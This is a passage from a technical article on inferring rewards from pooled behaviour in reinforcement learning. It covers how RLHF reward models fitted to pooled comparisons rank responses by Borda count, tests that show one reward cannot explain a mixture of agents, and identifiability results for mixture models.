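The noise has cancelled. When the noise is small, p and q are the two different best policies and the inequality is strict. The average over all noise values is therefore positive, so the teachers' average features differ between the two cases.

The ambiguity in the lemma remains if teachers err only about the features that matter and the observer doesn't know which those are. The same restriction applies to the paper's theorem that no algorithm can beat the average teacher in the worst case, which relies on a similar construction.

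An observer who knows how the noise is distributed can do better by modelling it than by matching averages. For problems with one state, Noothigattu and colleagues search for the shared weights that would lead teachers to choose each action as often as they did. They tested this on 500 simulated teachers with σ = 1, using three actions much like those in the lemma but only two features. Picking the most popular action failed when δ was below about 1, because the specialists were more popular than the best action. The search found the best action every time for all but the smallest values of δ.

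Like-mindedness therefore gives the observer a shared reward to aim at and a limit on how far the average teacher falls short of it. The observer can still do the calculation without like-mindedness, because any group of rewards has an average. For example, one could describe A and B at 75 to 25 as teachers with a shared difference of 0.69 and errors of +0.69 and −2.08. But B's error is three times the size of the supposed shared goal and reverses its direction. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that if the agents have "wildly divergent" rewards, the combined policy may not represent coherent behaviour.

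More demonstrators also help if they share a reward and differ only in how well they pursue it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves that each new demonstrator can only narrow the set of possible rewards, and that with enough coverage of the environment, no demonstrator has to be near-optimal.

### Pairwise comparisons and the Borda count

Developers of language models routinely fit a single reward to pooled choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses they choose. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The hidden policies here are those of the people making the comparisons.

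The usual model of these choices, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ as

P(y over y′) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(r(y) − r(y′)) ) ).

This is the soft-optimal choice between two actions at a temperature of 1. With two responses, the difference between the fitted scores is again the log of averaged probabilities. With three or more, the same scores have to fit comparisons that may conflict.

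*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out which responses a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks highest. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is or which instructions they followed. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and seriously harms the students who need it.

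They prove that the fit ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that it beats a response drawn at random from the set:

BC(a) = (1/m) Σ p(a, c), summing over all m responses c.

Here p(a, c) is the pooled probability that people choose a over c, and p(a, a) is set to 1/2. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

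The proof needs only the condition for the best fit. At the minimum of the usual loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference, and setting the derivative for a to zero gives

Σ σ( u(a) − u(c) ) = Σ p(a, c), summing over all c,

where u is the fitted score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), a use of the symbol unrelated to the noise level above. In other words, the fit predicts the correct total number of wins for each response. The right-hand side is m times the Borda count. The left-hand side is a function of u(a) that is the same for every response and always increases, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a similar proof and trace the underlying equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

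A fitted reward can match the totals even when it gets the individual comparisons wrong. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three responses where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. Three equally large groups of people could produce this pattern even if everyone had a consistent ranking. To match these probabilities, each fitted score difference around the loop would have to equal log 2, but the differences must add up to zero. All three Borda counts are equal, so the best fit gives every response the same score and predicts 1/2 for each comparison. Pooled action frequencies never conflict in this way, because in each state they are one set of choices from one fixed menu.

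Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average reward if hidden context adds noise that is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each, except for some unusual noise distributions. This case resembles the like-minded teachers, in that people differ only by random deviations from a shared set of values.

When people's values differ more systematically, the fitted reward may not rank a response first even if it wins every majority vote and has the highest average reward. In another example from the same paper, 60 percent of people value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response b is valued at 3 by 90 percent of people and at 1 by the other 10 percent, all of whom value a at 0. Everyone values response c at 2. Response a has the highest average, at 6 against 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and beats each of them with 60 percent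 of the vote. But the fitted reward ranks b first, because b beats c with 90 percent of the vote, which raises its Borda count to 0.60, above the 0.57 for a.

### A third response reverses the ranking

Under the Borda count, the order of two responses can depend on which other responses are available. Shirali and colleagues show this by adding a third response, y₃, to an example with two equally common types of people. Type A strongly prefers y₁ to y₂, type B strongly prefers y₂ to y₁, and neither type ranks y₃ first.

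| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average reward | Borda count without y₃ | Borda count with y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.499 | 0.62 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.501 | 0.55 |
| y₃ | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 0.34 |

Without y₃, the two types' preferences almost cancel out, and y₂'s fitted score is 0.01 higher than y₁'s. Adding y₃ puts y₁ ahead by 0.32, although neither type's preference between y₁ and y₂ has changed and y₂ still has the higher average reward. The order changes because both types prefer y₁ to y₃, so y₁ wins 86 percent of those comparisons, whereas type A prefers y₃ to y₂, so y₂ beats y₃ only 63 percent of the time.

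The fitted reward also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. In a variant where y₃ is worth 4 to both types, Shirali and colleagues found that raising its share of the sampled responses from 2 to 4 percent reversed the order of y₁ and y₂. They then estimated rewards from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 of them, changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change which answer came first.

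This sensitivity matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding paraphrases of one answer can change the scores of the others, even though the paraphrases provide almost no new information about what people want. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer must decide which responses count as similar.

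### The pooled reward as a compromise

The pooled reward is a reasonable summary for uses like the Google Maps route recommendations, which don't require it to match any one traveller's preferences. It reproduces how often the pool takes each action, and the pooled policy earns the same average return as the mixture under any reward, including A's and B's.

The pooled reward can also be a sensible compromise. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours responses that are broadly acceptable over ones that a narrow majority supports and others strongly oppose. If each response has its own free score, a response that everyone prefers to another also gets the higher score. This can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons may reverse the unanimous preference. Similarly, Noothigattu and colleagues prefer feature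 matching to picking a teacher at random because it combines what all the teachers did instead of following only one.

But a compromise can favour an option that few people care much about. Suppose, as Shirali and colleagues do, that a third of readers strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but medium summaries have the highest Borda count, by 0.502 to 0.499. Training a model to maximise the fitted reward can turn this tiny advantage into a strong tendency to write medium summaries. The same happens when A and B are mixed 75 to 25. The pooled policy goes Left 65 percent of the time, but an agent that maximised the pooled reward would always go Left, which neither A nor B does.

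Reading the pooled reward as anyone's goal is harder to defend. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the score also reflects how developers sampled the comparisons and which loss function they used, so pooled comparisons don't reveal a neutral "human preference". For example, Halpern and colleagues show that if developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, the ranking follows a different voting rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. Shirali and colleagues regard even a policy trained on the true average reward as a tool for making decisions, and argue against treating it as a representation of people's collective interests.

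Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when two known objectives are pooled. They trained one reward model on comparisons of chatbot responses judged by helpfulness, one on comparisons judged by harmlessness, and one on both sets together, with no label showing which standard applied. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4 percent of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7 percent, and the pooled model in 25.1 percent. The pooled model was also less accurate than the helpfulness model at judging which responses people found helpful, at 68.2 against 72.6 percent. Someone who read the pooled model's scores as one person's values would conclude that this person sometimes approves of harmful answers, even though half of the data came from a standard that almost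 always rejects them.

The fitted reward also changes with the mixing weights. The fitted difference between Left and Right is 0.62 if A acts in three quarters of the episodes and −0.62 if B does. An observer comparing the two data sets might conclude that the agent's goal had changed, although A and B choose exactly as before.

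## What observations can show that one reward is not enough?

To show that one reward is not enough, the observer has to keep the episodes separate or change the agent's situation, because some reward always makes action frequencies pooled from a single environment soft-optimal. Three such tests detect the coin-tossing agent: looking for repetition within an episode, moving the agent to a second environment, and giving it another option. All three rule out only restricted kinds of reward, such as those that depend on just the current state and action. If the reward can depend on everything that has happened in the episode, a single reward fits every trajectory.

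### Repetition within an episode

In the one-state Left/Right example, A goes Left twice in a row with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If a fair coin picks A or B for each episode, 34 percent of episodes begin with two Lefts. The pooled policy picks Left half the time whatever came before, so only 25 percent of its episodes begin that way. The figure is also 25 percent for any soft-optimal agent that goes Left half the time and whose reward depends only on the state and action, because its choices in a given state are independent of each other. Changing the temperature or shaping the reward does not alter that independence.

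If policy k picks Left with probability pₖ, and p̄ is the pooled frequency, the excess is

P(Left, Left) − p̄² = Σ wₖ (pₖ − p̄)², summing over the components k.

The right-hand side is the variance of the components' probabilities of picking Left, which is zero only if they all pick Left equally often. We can therefore use the frequency of two Lefts in a row to distinguish mixtures that have the same overall frequency of Left. For example, an equal mixture of policies that pick Left with probability 0.9 and 0.1 picks Left half the time overall and starts with two Lefts in 41 percent of episodes. A mixture with weight one quarter on a policy at 0.8 and three quarters on a policy at 0.4 also picks Left half the time, but starts with two Lefts in only 28 percent of episodes.

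The difference is clearer in longer episodes. An indifferent agent goes Left exactly five times in 25 percent of ten-step episodes, but the mixture of A and B does so in fewer than 3 percent. Even so, no single episode can rule out the pooled policy, because it gives a positive probability to every trajectory that the original process can produce, as Laroche and colleagues prove. The evidence is how often each trajectory occurs. Recovering the component policies takes more data than detecting that there are several.

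A positive result shows that more than one policy produced the behaviour, or that the agent has memory. It doesn't show that the policies had different goals, since one goal pursued at two temperatures would also produce extra repetition. The test can also miss a mixture. In the two-state example, where Right leads from s1 to s2, the pooled policy reproduces the mixture's trajectories exactly, so the observer has to change something to detect the mixture.

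### A second environment

Suppose the observer swaps the two actions' effects in s1, so that Left leads to s2 and Right ends the episode. In s2, either action still ends the episode. A now reaches s2 in 80 percent of its episodes instead of 20 percent, while B reaches it in 20 percent instead of 80. The pooled frequency of Left in s2 rises from 0.32 to

(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.68.

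Only the immediate rewards matter in s2, because nothing follows either action. The reward for Left in s2 must be 0.75λ lower than the reward for Right to fit the first environment and 0.75λ higher to fit the second, so no single reward can fit both. Assuming a different temperature in each environment doesn't help, because a temperature can weaken or strengthen a preference but can't reverse it.

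The calculation assumes that A and B behave the same way in both environments, but soft-optimal agents often don't. If A had a reward of 1.39 for Left and 0 for Right, with a temperature of 1 and no discounting, reaching s2 would be worth 1.61 to it. In s1 it would then pick Left with probability 0.44 in the first environment, where Right leads to s2, and 0.95 in the second, where Left leads there.

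One way to keep the policies fixed is to give component k the reward log πₖ(a) at temperature 1. Its expected reward at each step is Σ πₖ(a) log πₖ(a), the negative of its entropy bonus. The two cancel, so the value of future steps is always zero and the agent has no reason to prolong the episode or cut it short. It picks action a with probability exp(log πₖ(a)) = πₖ(a) in every environment. Each component therefore has a reward that fits its behaviour in both environments, even though no single reward fits the pooled behaviour in both.

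The reversal doesn't depend on this convenient choice. If each component instead gets 1.39 for its preferred action and 0 for the other, the pooled frequency of Left in s2 still rises from 0.42 to 0.58.

Cao and colleagues connect the need to know the agent's actual reward to a warning by the economist Robert Lucas. He argued that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a model fitted to past behaviour can fail under a new economic policy. Pooling worsens this problem because a pooled policy can change even when every decision rule in the pool stays the same.

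### Either no common reward or essentially one

The two-state example is a special case of a more general result. Let π be the policy observed in one environment and π̃ the policy observed in another, with a tilde marking everything that belongs to the second. Any reward that makes both policies soft-optimal must have the form that Cao and colleagues derived for a single policy, once in each environment:

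λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] = λ log π̃(a | s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[ṽ(s′)], for every s and a.

The observer knows the policies, the transition probabilities and the discount factors. The unknowns are the value functions v and ṽ, each of which has one value per state. With n states and k actions, this gives n × k linear equations in 2n unknowns.

A system of linear equations may have no solution. If it has one, every other solution differs from it by a solution to the same system with the policy terms removed:

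w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)], for every s and a.

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if this last equation holds only when w or w̃ is constant. They prove in their second theorem that, for such a pair, either no reward is common to both policies or the common reward is unique up to an added constant.

Counting parameters suggests that a common reward is a demanding requirement. With n states and k actions, an observer of two environments sees 2n(k − 1) independent action frequencies. A reward has only nk − 1 numbers that can affect them, because adding the same constant to every reward value leaves behaviour unchanged. With ten states and five actions, 49 numbers would have to account for 80 frequencies, so two policies chosen without regard to a shared reward will almost never fit one.

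The two-state example isn't value-distinguishing, because the agent never returns to s1 and so adding the same constant to both rewards there changes nothing. This affects only uniqueness, and the conflict in s2 still rules out a common reward.

The example satisfies the condition if we change it slightly, so that the agent returns to s1 whenever it would have stopped and keeps the same policy for a very long episode. A alone then has exactly one common reward, up to a constant, which is −0.22 for Left and −1.61 for Right in both states. The pool has no common reward, because the frequency of Left in s2 is 0.36 in the first environment and 0.64 in the second.

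### Choosing the second environment

Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check as stated, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an equivalent one that a computer can check directly. For each action a, the matrices T₁ and T₂ contain the transition probabilities in the two environments, and I − γ₁T₁ is placed beside I − γ₂T₂ to form a block, where I is the identity matrix. Stacking the blocks for all the actions gives a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns. The two environments identify a shared reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank can't be higher, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour.

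Many pairs of environments pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs with 18 states and five actions, and the matrix for every pair had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a hundred-cell grid that differed only in how often the agent slipped to a neighbouring cell also passed. If the observer has only estimates of the transition probabilities, the test needs a safety margin, because tiny errors can change the rank. With five actions and discount factors of 0.9, the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing the required rank, must exceed about 2.8 times the largest error in the transition matrices.

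Changing only the discount factor can also be enough if the actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. Stacking the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others must give a matrix of rank n − 1. The looping version of the two-state example meets this condition because n − 1 is 1 and Left and Right lead to different places from s1.

But Rolland and colleagues assume that all the observed agents share one reward, and a pair of environments that identifies such a reward may fail to expose a mixture. In the looping example, A and B with their logarithmic rewards act the same under any discount factor, and so does the pool. The logarithm of the pooled policy therefore fits both data sets. By the theorem it is the only reward that does, apart from a constant:

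| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | −0.58 | −0.82 |
| s2 | −1.01 | −0.45 |

According to this reward, the agent prefers Left in s1 and Right in s2, but neither A nor B has both preferences. The observer has met the uniqueness condition and still inferred the wrong reward. If the components keep their policies, a second environment can expose them only if it changes the share of visits to some state that comes from each component. Swapping the actions in s1 changes these shares, but changing the discount factor doesn't.

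Some rewards remain ambiguous however many environments the observer tries. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes independently of what the agent does, as the weather or a stock market might. An agent might value sunshine, but if it can't affect the weather, an observer can't learn this from its choices. The hidden coin is a variable of this kind. An observer could add it to the state and fit both A and B with a single reward that depends on how the coin landed. But adding a constant to all of A's rewards and not to B's would leave behaviour unchanged, so the data could not show whether A or B gets more reward overall.

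Observations can be enough to predict behaviour in a new environment even when they don't identify the reward. If observing behaviour in two environments already gives all the information about the reward that a third could add, then every reward that fits the first two gives the same behaviour in the third. Rolland and colleagues express this as another rank condition and test it on a model of a firm's investment decisions, in which productivity varies independently of what the firm does. The matrix had rank 552 and would have needed rank 799 to identify the reward, yet the fitted reward correctly predicted behaviour when productivity became much more volatile. In a grid with four wind directions, observing four agents under different winds was enough to predict behaviour under any other distribution of winds, although the reward was still not unique.

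An observer can use this to test the assumption that there is only one reward. If the condition holds but the prediction fails, at least one assumption is wrong, and it may be the shared reward.

### A changed menu

Another test changes the options in a single state and needs neither long episodes nor new transition probabilities. Add a third action, Straight, to the one-state example. Suppose A values Straight exactly as much as Left, and B values it so little that B practically never picks it. All three actions lead back to the same state.

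For a single soft-optimal agent, the ratio of Left to Right choices depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding an option doesn't change it. A's ratio stays at 4 to 1 and B's at 1 to 4, but the pooled ratio falls from 1 to about 0.71.

| | Left | Right | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Pooled | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| One reward, fitted to Straight | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

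A chooses Straight 44 percent of the time and B never does. A's share of the remaining Left and Right choices therefore drops from 50 to 36 percent, which makes B's preference for Right more visible. This resembles s2, where the route into the state determined which policy supplied most of the data.

An option that appeals equally to both components would reveal nothing. If A and B each chose Straight a third of the time, the pooled ratio would stay at 1. So the observer must either have some idea of what the hidden policies might disagree about or try many options.

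A single agent can also fail this test. In the economists' account of soft optimality, the private shocks to the actions' rewards are independent. Suppose instead that Straight is a near-copy of Left, like the same bus in a different colour, and shares its shock. An agent that is indifferent on average between Left and Right would still go Right half the time and would split the other half equally between Left and Straight. The ratio of Left to Right would fall from 1 to 0.5, even though there is only one agent and its average rewards have not changed. A change in the ratio therefore rules out the combination of fixed average rewards and independent shocks, but it does not show that there are several goals.

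### One reward for whole histories

A single agent with memory can reproduce the repetition in the mixture's episodes. Suppose the agent goes Left with probability 0.5 on its first step, with probability 0.68 after a Left and with probability 0.32 after a Right. It starts with two Lefts in 0.5 × 0.68 = 34 percent of episodes, as the mixture does, and the other three pairs of actions match too. An observer of the mixture would predict the same probabilities after seeing the first choice. A Left raises the probability that A is acting from 0.5 to 0.8, so the next choice is Left with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

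The same construction works for episodes of any length. Let h be the history of the episode up to the current state s, and let Pₖ(h) be the product of the probabilities that policy k gives to the actions in h. The single agent then takes action a with probability

σ(a | h) = Σ wₖ Pₖ(h) πₖ(a | s) / Σ wₖ Pₖ(h), summing over the components k.

The probability of a whole sequence of actions is the product of these fractions. Each numerator is the next fraction's denominator, so everything cancels except the last numerator, which is the mixture's probability for that sequence. The environment's transition probabilities multiply both sides equally, so they make no difference.

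This is part of Kuhn's theorem, which Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. A player can randomise once, by choosing a complete plan at the start of the game, or afresh at every move. The theorem states that the two methods are equally powerful if the player never forgets what it has seen and done. Each strategy of one kind then has a match of the other kind that gives every course of play the same probability against any opponent. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, call such matching strategies outcome-equivalent. The equivalence depends on the player's memory. *Quantum Coordination without Conditioning under Restricted Information* (2026) notes that when each decision draws on only part of the past, a shared random draw at the start can produce patterns that no set of separate decision rules can.

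The single agent also has a reward if we treat each history as a state, with each action leading to a longer history. This is still a Markov decision process, because the current state contains everything that came before. If episodes have a maximum length, there are finitely many histories, so the formula of Cao and colleagues applies. At a temperature of 1, the reward log σ(a | h) makes the history-dependent policy soft-optimal, and therefore accounts for the probability of every trajectory.

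For the coin-tossing agent, this reward describes something like a habit. Left and Right are worth the same at the start. Left is worth 0.75 more than Right after one Left, and 1.18 more after two. With more Lefts, the difference approaches 1.39, which is A's own preference. An observer who sees only complete trajectories cannot tell whether a coin selected one of two fixed policies or a single agent came to prefer whatever it had been doing.

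Laroche and colleagues make the same point by defining a policy as any rule that gives action probabilities for each history. Two policies that give the same probabilities for every history an agent can reach are indistinguishable, whatever mechanism produces them. Under this definition, the mixture and the agent with a habit are the same policy.

The history-dependent reward also passes the second-environment test. In the original two-state example, the agent reaches s2 after going Right, and the reward makes it go Left with probability 0.32. With the actions swapped, it reaches s2 after going Left, and the same reward makes it go Left again with probability 0.68. The reward works in both environments because A and B keep the same policies. Memory alone doesn't explain the effect of changing the menu, because the ratio of Left to Right shifts on the first choice, before there is any history.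 But an observer can explain it by including the menu in the state and letting the rewards for Left and Right depend on whether Straight is available.

Each test is therefore a test of a restriction on the reward:

| Observation | Mixture of A and B | One restricted reward | Restriction on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Lefts in a row | 0.34 | 0.25 | Ignores earlier choices |
| Left in s2, in the two environments | 0.32 and 0.68 | Same in both | Ignores the route into s2 |
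| Left-to-Right ratio after adding Straight | 0.71 | 1 | Ignores the menu |

An observer can test whether an agent has one goal or several only after deciding what a goal may depend on. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it makes a cold room colder. No reward that depends only on the room's temperature would explain both this cooling and the warming the thermostat produces when wired to a heater. A reward for switching on when the room is cold would explain both, but few people would call that a goal.

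Limiting the agent's memory is another possible restriction. The mixture needs to store only which policy the coin selected. The equivalent single agent has to keep track of how many more Lefts than Rights it has taken, and in an endless episode that number has no upper limit. Main and Randour show more generally that some finite-memory agents that randomise both at the start and at each move have no equivalent among finite-memory agents that randomise only at each move. In practice the restriction may not help much. Once Lefts outnumber Rights by five, the probability of another Left is within 0.001 of its limit of 0.8, so an agent with a small counter would be very hard to tell from the mixture.

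An observer who can interfere with the agent can do better by forcing its first move. Under the mixture, a forced Left carries no information about the coin, so the agent freely goes Left on the next step with probability 0.5. An agent with a real habit would do so with probability 0.68. This test still assumes that the reward treats forced and free moves alike, because a reward that treated them differently could fit either outcome.

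### From one setting to another

The second-environment test also assumes that the agent understands the new environment as the observer does. If it doesn't, its behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much an agent's behaviour in one setting reveals about its behaviour in another. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world, picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model, and correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original setting. They also assume that the observer can see the utility of each outcome. Even then, the observer may be unable to predict a single choice in the new setting.

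The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. In the original setting, treatment 1 gives good results in 60 percent of patients and treatment 0 in 40 percent. The system then has to treat patients whose blood pressure is held at a particular level by another drug. Only 40 percent of the original patients had that level naturally. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, so this group adds 0.2 to treatment 1's average advantage across all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent would respond at that level, and their results could shift the average by up to 0.6 in favour of either treatment. The system may therefore estimate that treatment 1 is anything from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than treatment 0.

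Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on all the original data. Under one, treatment 1 succeeds in 80 percent of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20 percent. Under the other, treatment 1 succeeds in 40 percent and treatment 0 in 80 percent. A system with the second model would switch from treatment 1 to treatment 0 without any change in its goal, and an observer who used the first model might take the switch as evidence of a second goal.

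An agent is called weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. In the treatment example, the observer can rule out a treatment only if its known disadvantage is larger than the share of patients for whom there is no evidence. This is more likely when the new conditions were already common in the old setting. Data from additional environments can narrow the range further.

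The result is much worse when the agent learns that something has changed but nobody specifies how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any decision in this case, regardless of the earlier data. Partial information helps somewhat. Suppose the observer knows that 90 percent of a new population has the relevant blood pressure, but not what caused the increase. Among patients with that blood pressure, the system could believe treatment 1 to be up to 0.55 worse than treatment 0, and the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

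These results assume that the observer can see the agent's utility, which is what IRL is trying to infer. Bellot and colleagues find that, without an assumption about how the agent's utility relates to the recorded outcomes, behaviour in the old setting permits no conclusion about the new one. But if the agent regards at least 90 percent of the recorded good outcomes as good, it could believe treatment 1 to be at most 0.64 worse, compared with 0.4 when the observer sees the utility.

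Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model and a goal. Levine also describes a way to infer an agent's beliefs, but it requires knowing the agent's utility. An observer gradually changes the odds that a patient has one condition or another and notes when the agent switches treatments. At the switch, the agent must consider the two treatments equally good, which gives an equation for its estimate of their effects.

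Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that experiments in specially designed environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent sees the whole state, maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. In one of their tests, the language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid that also contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The model may have been somewhat attracted to keys, or it may have wrongly believed that it needed one, and its moves alone don't show which.

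## When can the hidden policies and their rewards be recovered?

An observer can recover the hidden policies from whole trajectories if each trajectory contains enough choices and the policies differ in enough of the states visited. For two policies and two actions, three choices per trajectory are enough, and m policies can require as many as 2m − 1. The rewards are harder to recover, because many reward functions are consistent with even a perfectly known policy.

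### Pairs and triples

The frequency of two Lefts in a row can reveal that behaviour comes from a mixture, but not which policies are in the mixture. The mixture of A and B goes Left half the time and starts with two Lefts in 34 percent of episodes. Another mixture gives the same two figures by using a policy that goes Left with probability 0.3 in nine episodes out of thirteen, and one that goes Left with probability 0.95 in the other four. The two mixtures can be told apart only by data that includes the third choice or later ones.

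| Probability of Left in each component | One Left | Two Lefts | Three Lefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (weight 1/2) and 0.2 (1/2) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.260 |
| 0.3 (9/13) and 0.95 (4/13) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.283 |

An observer who sees two choices per episode would therefore have two quite different accounts of the agent's goals. At a temperature of 1, A and B have reward differences of +1.39 and −1.39, so the agent has two opposite goals that are equally strong and equally common. In the other mixture, the differences are −0.85 and +2.94, so the agent usually has a mild preference for Right and sometimes a strong one for Left. Infinitely many other accounts are possible, because any two policies on opposite sides of 0.5 fit the observed pairs of choices, given suitable weights, if their distances from 0.5 multiply to 0.09.

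The third choice settles the matter. Let p and q be the two unknown probabilities of Left, and let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the frequencies of episodes that start with one, two and three Lefts. Both p and q are solutions of x² = sx − t, where s = p + q and t = pq. Averaging this equation over the mixture, and then doing the same after multiplying it by x, gives

m₂ = s m₁ − t and m₃ = s m₂ − t m₁.

With m₃ = 0.26, the solution is s = 1 and t = 0.16, so the policies are at 0.8 and 0.2. With m₃ = 0.2825, it is s = 1.25 and t = 0.285, which gives 0.95 and 0.3. In each case, m₁ then determines the weights.

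This calculation assumes that the observer knows the frequencies exactly. An observer who had to estimate them would need about 1,500 episodes before the gap between 0.26 and 0.2825 was twice the standard error. If the episodes were longer, the observer could tell the two mixtures apart after far fewer of them.

### How many choices an episode needs

Counting unknowns suggests that recovering m policies requires each agent to make at least 2m − 1 choices in the same state. A mixture of m policies has m probabilities of choosing Left and m − 1 free weights, which makes 2m − 1 unknowns. If an agent makes n choices between Left and Right in that state, their order carries no information about which policy is acting, so the data give only n independent numbers (the frequencies of one Left, two Lefts and so on up to n).

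Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, proved that 2m − 1 choices per group are always enough to identify a mixture of m components. Their theorem requires only that the choices in each group are independent draws from the same component, and it doesn't restrict the components or the number of actions. They also proved that 2m − 2 choices per group are not always enough, because for every m there is a mixture of m components that they fail to identify.

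The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two mixtures, each with at most m policies and none in common, gave the same distribution over 2m − 1 choices. Subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2m distributions, one for each policy, that equals zero even though every weight is nonzero. Vandermeulen and Scott show that this is impossible, because the distributions that 2m different policies produce over 2m − 1 independent choices are linearly independent. With only 2m − 2 choices, these distributions can be linearly dependent. Their counterexample uses policies that are all blends of the same two distributions, as policies with only two actions always are.

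The theorem compares a mixture only with others that have the same number of components or fewer, so a mixture with more components can still match. Policies that choose Left with probability 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, with weights 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, produce each triple exactly as often as A and B do. An observer with three choices per episode therefore can't rule out that the agent is indifferent in more than half of the episodes. A fourth choice rules out this three-policy mixture, which starts with four Lefts in 21.6 percent of episodes, compared with 20.6 percent for A and B. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) lists the general result that with 2m observations per group, no other mixture fits the data from a mixture of m components, however many components the other mixture has.

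More actions usually make the policies easier to separate. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher prove that (2m − 1)/(k − 1) choices per episode, rounded up, are enough to separate m policies over k actions if every set of k policies is linearly independent. Policies picked at random meet this condition with probability one. Ten policies therefore need 19 choices per episode with two actions, but typically only 5 with five actions and 3 with ten.

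### Kruskal's condition

The figure of three comes from a theorem about three-way tables that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977. Suppose each record contains three observations that are independent of each other once we know which policy is acting. For each observation, write down a matrix with one row per policy, containing the probabilities of the possible outcomes under that policy. The matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If the three ranks satisfy

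I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2m + 2,

then the joint distribution of the three observations determines the policies and their weights, apart from the names of the policies.

A and B just meet the condition. Each of the three choices has a matrix with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which has rank 2, so the ranks add up to 6, and the requirement is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. Three policies would need a sum of 8, which three Left/Right choices can't reach. But if an episode has five choices, the observer can group them into three observations of two, two and one choices. These have ranks of 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 8. The formula 2m − 1 also gives five choices for three policies.

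Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, used this grouping to extend Kruskal's theorem to a wide range of models with hidden classes. They showed that 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 two-outcome observations are enough to identify almost every mixture of m components, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 components that is 15 observations, whereas 2m − 1 would be 199. Fewer are needed because each observation can have its own probabilities, as choices in 15 different states would. Fifteen choices in the same state repeat the same probabilities and contain much less information.

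The words "almost every" allow for exceptions. Allman and colleagues call a model strictly identifiable if any two different mixtures produce different data, and generically identifiable if any exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible mixtures. Biologists have long used mixtures of two-outcome observations to classify bacteria, even though these mixtures are not strictly identifiable. Allman and colleagues argue that generic identifiability explains why these models work well in practice and is usually enough for data analysis.

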